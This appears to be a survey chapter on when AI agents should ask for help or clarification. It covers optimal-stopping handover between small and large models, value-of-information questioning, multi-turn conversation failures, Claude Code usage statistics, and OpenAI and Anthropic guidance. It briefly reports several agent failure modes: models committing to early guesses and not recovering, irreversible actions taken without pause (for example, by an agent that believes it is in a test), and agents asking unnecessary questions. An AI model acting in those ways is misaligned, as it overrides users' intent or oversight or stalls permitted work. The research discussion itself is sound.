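*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) applies optimal stopping to a small language model that can hand its task to a larger one partway through an answer. The small model's choice resembles the steward's choice between questioning more trustees and passing the decision to a reviewer, though the help comes from a model rather than a person.

The small model tracks the probability *b* that its answer will be correct if it finishes alone. Each step of its writing gives a signal, such as how evenly it spreads its probabilities over the possible next words. A model can be confident and wrong, so in Shaikh's method designers first run the small model on problems with known answers to learn how strongly each signal indicates a correct one. The model then updates *b* by Bayes' rule, much as the steward does after each trustee's answer.

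In Shaikh's simulation, each signal *e* is a number between 0 and 1 that tends to be lower when the answer will be correct. Each signal multiplies the odds of success by ((1 − *e*)/*e*)². For the small model, the probability of success starts at 0.60. A first signal of 0.4 would raise it to 0.77, and one of 0.6 would lower it to 0.40.

Let κ be the cost of each step the small model takes, γ the cost of handing over, *L* the cost of a wrong answer and *q* the probability that the larger model answers correctly. Handing over has an expected cost of γ + (1 − *q*)*L*. If the small model has taken *t* of its *T* steps, finishing alone has an expected cost of (*T* − *t*)κ + (1 − *b*)*L*. Comparing the two gives a simple rule, which is to hand over when

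$$b < q - \frac{\gamma}{L} + \frac{(T-t)\kappa}{L}$$

The steward can use the same formula once it has run out of trustees. Its reviewer is right 90 per cent of the time and takes up attention worth 5, and a wrong choice loses 100. The threshold is therefore 0.90 − 5/100 = 0.85. The steward should hand over at a lead of 2, where its probability is 0.845, and commit at a lead of 3.

Shaikh calls this rule "myopic" because it compares handing over now with never handing over, and ignores the option of doing so later. It makes the small model ask for help too soon, much as the steward's similarly shortsighted one-step rule makes the steward commit too soon. In the simulation, κ is 0.002, γ is 0.15, *L* is 1, *q* is 0.90 and *T* is 40, so the threshold after the first step is 0.828. Even the encouraging signal of 0.4 leaves the model below this threshold. A model following this rule hands over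 62 per cent of its questions after a single step.

The optimal rule also counts the value of waiting for more evidence. Like the steward's recursion, it works backwards from the last step, but it minimises cost instead of maximising value:

$$V_t(b) = \min\{\,\gamma + (1-q)L,\;\; \kappa + E[V_{t+1}(b_{t+1})]\,\}$$

Shaikh proves that the best policy is to hand over whenever *b* is at or below a threshold that can change from step to step. The proof assumes the signals are independent of one another, given whether the answer will be correct. In the simulation, the threshold rises only from 0.02 to 0.08 during the answer, then jumps to 0.75 at the last step, when there is nothing more to learn.

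These low thresholds make sense because each extra step adds so little loss. Handing over a question has an expected loss of 0.25, which the small model would avoid if it were right. When its probability of being right is 0.10, certainty about whether it was right would therefore save 0.025 on average, equal to the loss from 12 more steps. If the loss per step were ten times as large, the model should hand over every question at the start. For the same reason, the steward does best to consult its reviewer on the first day.

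The table compares the rules on 40,000 simulated questions. The last column gives the total penalty for errors, computation and handing questions over.

| Rule | Correct answers | Cost of computing and handing over | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model always finishes | 60.1% | 0.080 | 0.479 |
| Larger model answers everything | 90.1% | 0.150 | 0.249 |
| Myopic rule | 93.4% | 0.129 | 0.195 |
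| Small model finishes, then decides whether to hand over | 95.9% | 0.140 | 0.181 |
| Hand over after one bad signal | 95.6% | 0.117 | 0.161 |
| Hand over below a constant probability | 95.8% | 0.111 | 0.153 |
| Optimal rule | 96.0% | 0.111 | 0.151 |

The optimal rule costs much less than the myopic one, but it barely improves on a well-chosen constant threshold. Its advantage over a constant threshold is that designers can calculate it from the costs without trying out different values. The optimal rule is also more accurate than the larger model, but Shaikh warns against reading anything into this because the simulation gives the larger model the same chance of success on every question, however hard.

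Errors in the small model's belief can do more harm than a slightly worse rule. Shaikh proves that, at the myopic threshold, the expected extra loss is at most *L* times the average error in *b*. To test the effect of such errors, Shaikh made some wrong answers produce the same signals as correct ones. When 30 per cent of wrong answers did so, accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 per cent. The small model also asked for help on 37 per cent of questions instead of 47, because many of its failures looked like successes.

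Shaikh then tested the approach on 257 short programming tasks, using versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Alone, the small model solved 62.3 per cent of the tasks and the larger one 80.9 per cent. With a constant threshold of 0.5, the small model handed 37 per cent of the tasks to the larger one, on average 29 per cent of the way through its answer. Together the two solved 74.7 per cent while generating slightly fewer tokens than the small model alone. A system that let the small model finish before deciding whether to hand over reached about the same accuracy as this combination, but generated 41 per cent more tokens than the small model alone.

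Counting tokens understates the computing needed to hand over a task, because each token from the larger model takes more. The larger model solved about 96 per cent of the tasks that the small model could solve but only 56 per cent of those the small model couldn't, so it was less help where it was needed most. A reviewer would likewise be less help to the steward if both tended to find the same cases hard. The experiment used a constant threshold, so it didn't test the optimal rule, which has been tried only in simulation.

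The small model's belief that its answer would succeed became more accurate as it wrote. In pairs of one answer that would succeed and one that would fail, the belief was higher for the successful answer 51 per cent of the time at the beginning, little better than chance, and 76 per cent of the time at the end. Handing over early saves computing but relies on a less accurate belief.

The same mathematics would apply to an agent unsure about its values, but training its belief would be much harder. In the programming experiment, automatic tests showed which answers were correct. In the simulation, just 25 labelled runs were enough to bring the loss to within 0.0016 of the ideal. But designers can't label even 25 readings of a contested value as right or wrong without first settling the question the agent is supposed to be unsure about.

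### Choosing questions by what they are worth

Other systems ask the user questions. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have an agent weigh the value of an answer against the mental effort the user needs to give it. The agent stops asking when the effort is greater. They criticise the common alternative, a fixed confidence threshold, because designers have to tune it for each task. Other existing methods don't account for how much is at stake.

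Suppose an agent is 80 per cent sure which of two things a user wants, and interrupting the user to ask does 2 units of harm. If a wrong guess in a game does 5 units of harm, a reliable answer prevents 1 unit on average, so the agent should guess. If booking the wrong flight does 200 units of harm, the answer prevents 40 on average, so the agent should ask. A fixed confidence threshold would get one of these cases wrong, because the agent would ask in both if the threshold were 90 per cent and in neither if it were 75 per cent.

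Dong and colleagues tested their method on the game Twenty Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Without any tuning, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in all four, by up to 1.36 utility points when questions carried a high penalty. This is good evidence for including the stakes in a stopping rule. But the experimenters could put a value on each outcome, just as the right programme is worth 100 in the running example. An agent has no such figure if how bad an outcome would be depends on which interpretation of its values is right.

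Developers can also train models to ask better questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) introduces CIGAsk, a method that teaches models to clarify using a form of information gain. *CaRT* (2025) treats deciding when to stop as a separate skill from choosing what to ask. It notes that standard language models usually answer without seeking more information. Even OpenAI's Deep Research, a system that prepares research reports, asked only one clarifying question, according to the paper.

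### Acting on an early assumption

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task in simulated conversations, giving them either complete instructions at the start or details spread over several turns. Performance was 39 per cent lower on average when the details came over several turns. The models often guessed missing details and attempted a complete solution too early, then relied on that attempt too heavily, and they didn't recover once they had made a mistake.

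The steward would make this mistake if it began planning the scanning after one trustee's answer and then read every later answer in light of that plan. The models in the experiment could have corrected their answers later in the conversation, but they behaved as if they had committed to them. An agent can therefore lose the benefit of a reversible choice by failing to reconsider it.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes part of this conclusion. It argues that making an early assumption and offering a tentative answer isn't simply a mistake, and that the simulated users were unusually passive in not correcting the model's wrong assumptions. Rewriting the users' input to make their intent clearer recovered much of the lost performance across a range of models.

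Whether an agent should ask or proceed on a stated assumption depends on how reliably someone will correct the assumption if it is wrong. Suppose the agent's best guess is right 70 per cent of the time, and the user loses 2 points by answering a question, 5 by correcting a wrong draft, and 100 if nobody notices that a draft is wrong. If the user notices every wrong draft, drafting first loses 1.5 points on average, which is better than asking. Otherwise, drafting is better only when the user catches more than about 98 per cent of the errors. A user can easily spot the wrong colour on a chart, but an assumption about what the founder valued is much harder to check, even if the steward states it openly.

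The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes that theories of the value of information and earlier research on how interruptions affect people's work both predict this, but that recent frameworks for language-model agents had not measured it. The paper measures it in experiments that force a clarification into an agent's work. For the steward, the same letter from the founder would be worth up to 50 before the first binding is cut and much less afterwards.

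Ask2Decide, a test from November 2026, measures whether agents ask about the facts that matter (*From Questions to Decisions*, 2026). An agent receives a request with incomplete records and must produce a plan. An operator knows the missing facts but answers only questions about specific objects, so the agent can't ask for everything it needs at once. A judge then scores the plan against the true conditions.

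Each task is an optimisation problem, so one can calculate how much worse a plan will be if a particular fact stays hidden. Paired cases called twins serve as controls, in which the hidden fact makes no difference to the plan. For example, an agent planning deliveries should find out whether a bridge on its best route is closed, but it does not need to know this about a bridge it would never cross. The test also compares each result with what the agent achieves when it has all the facts, because an agent that still fails has a problem with planning rather than asking.

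Unlike information gain, this measure counts only facts that affect the decision. But the judge needs to know the true conditions. A similar test for values would need a judge who already knew the correct interpretation, so it could show whether an agent had learned the judge's view but not whether that view was right.

### What a coding agent does in use

Data from deployed agents show how often they ask questions and how often people intervene. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people used its coding agent, Claude Code, and its models in other companies' software from late 2025 to early 2026. A turn in Claude Code begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months, then fell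 somewhat.

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed turns.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
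| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the third reason is clearly about what the user meant, though some choices between approaches may be too. The agent therefore stopped for many reasons unrelated to interpretation. The figures also don't show whether it stopped at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may have asked unnecessary questions, and that features such as a planning mode may have affected how often it stopped.

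Users with about 10 sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9 per cent. About a third of all interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. If that share was the same for both groups, users stepped in for this reason in only 2 to 3 per cent of turns. They could also correct the agent after it finished, so the low rate doesn't show that they missed its other mistakes. The figures do show that real users are less passive than the simulated ones but don't constantly check the agent's assumptions.

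Experienced users also let the agent do more without asking. New users approved all its actions automatically in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision, from approving individual steps to intervening when something goes wrong. This can work well for code, where a failed test or a strange edit reveals the problem. It would work less well when the agent misreads a value, because the mistake might produce no visible fault.

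In a separate sample of nearly a million actions taken through other companies' software, about 73 per cent appeared to have some human involvement and 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Even at that rate, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55 per cent chance of taking at least one irreversible action if such actions were spread evenly, but they are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, such as sending emails to customers. Humans appeared to be involved in 67 per cent of actions on complex tasks, compared with 87 per cent on the simplest.

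### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) told models to consider which of their actions depended on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. It called for extra care with actions hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Its advice on questions resembles value-of-information reasoning, because it directs them to assumptions that could change what the model does.

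The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 2026. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model facing an ambiguous request should try to cover all the plausible readings if it can. It should seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative, and check with users who might not endorse their request on reflection, for example by pointing out that they may regret sending an angry email. But OpenAI doesn't want a model that "privately decides" what a person really wants, or that treats its prediction of what the person would eventually choose as the person's decision.

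That last principle limits how far a model can replace asking with thinking. A steward with a living founder could not commit to a reading just because it was 93 per cent sure what the founder would say after careful thought. It would have to raise the considerations and let the founder decide. The principle helps less when the founder is dead, and the steward can't cover both readings because the endowment pays for only one programme.

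The new version also lets users explicitly override OpenAI's rule on controlling and communicating side effects, which nobody could override before. Mowshowitz regrets this, though it may make little practical difference given what users could already authorise. A stricter rule tells models to treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. Without such a rule, an agent that wrongly believed it was in a test might see no reason to pause before an irreversible action.

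Anthropic leaves the decision about when to ask mostly to Claude. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), it generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures. It wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out any such rules itself. Anthropic describes the document as the final authority on its vision for Claude, but accepts that Claude's behaviour may not always live up to that vision.

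Anthropic's products also impose limits that don't depend on Claude's judgment. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* explains that, by default, Claude Code can read files in its working directory without asking but needs a person's approval before it changes code or systems. Similarly, an agent managing expenses might notice overspending on software by itself, but the company would probably want to give approval before the agent cancels any subscriptions. These limits apply however confident the agent is, so they also protect against confident mistakes. But users can grant lasting permission for routine tasks, so that the agent no longer has to stop for approval.

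Written guidance doesn't settle the hard cases. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of OpenAI's document is that in many of its added examples, several principles support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do when principles conflict. A request to delete files that the user obviously needs is an easy case of this kind, because caution, honesty and respect for the user's wishes all favour asking first. Such examples don't help a steward decide how long an answer is worth waiting for when its trustees disagree and the paper is crumbling.
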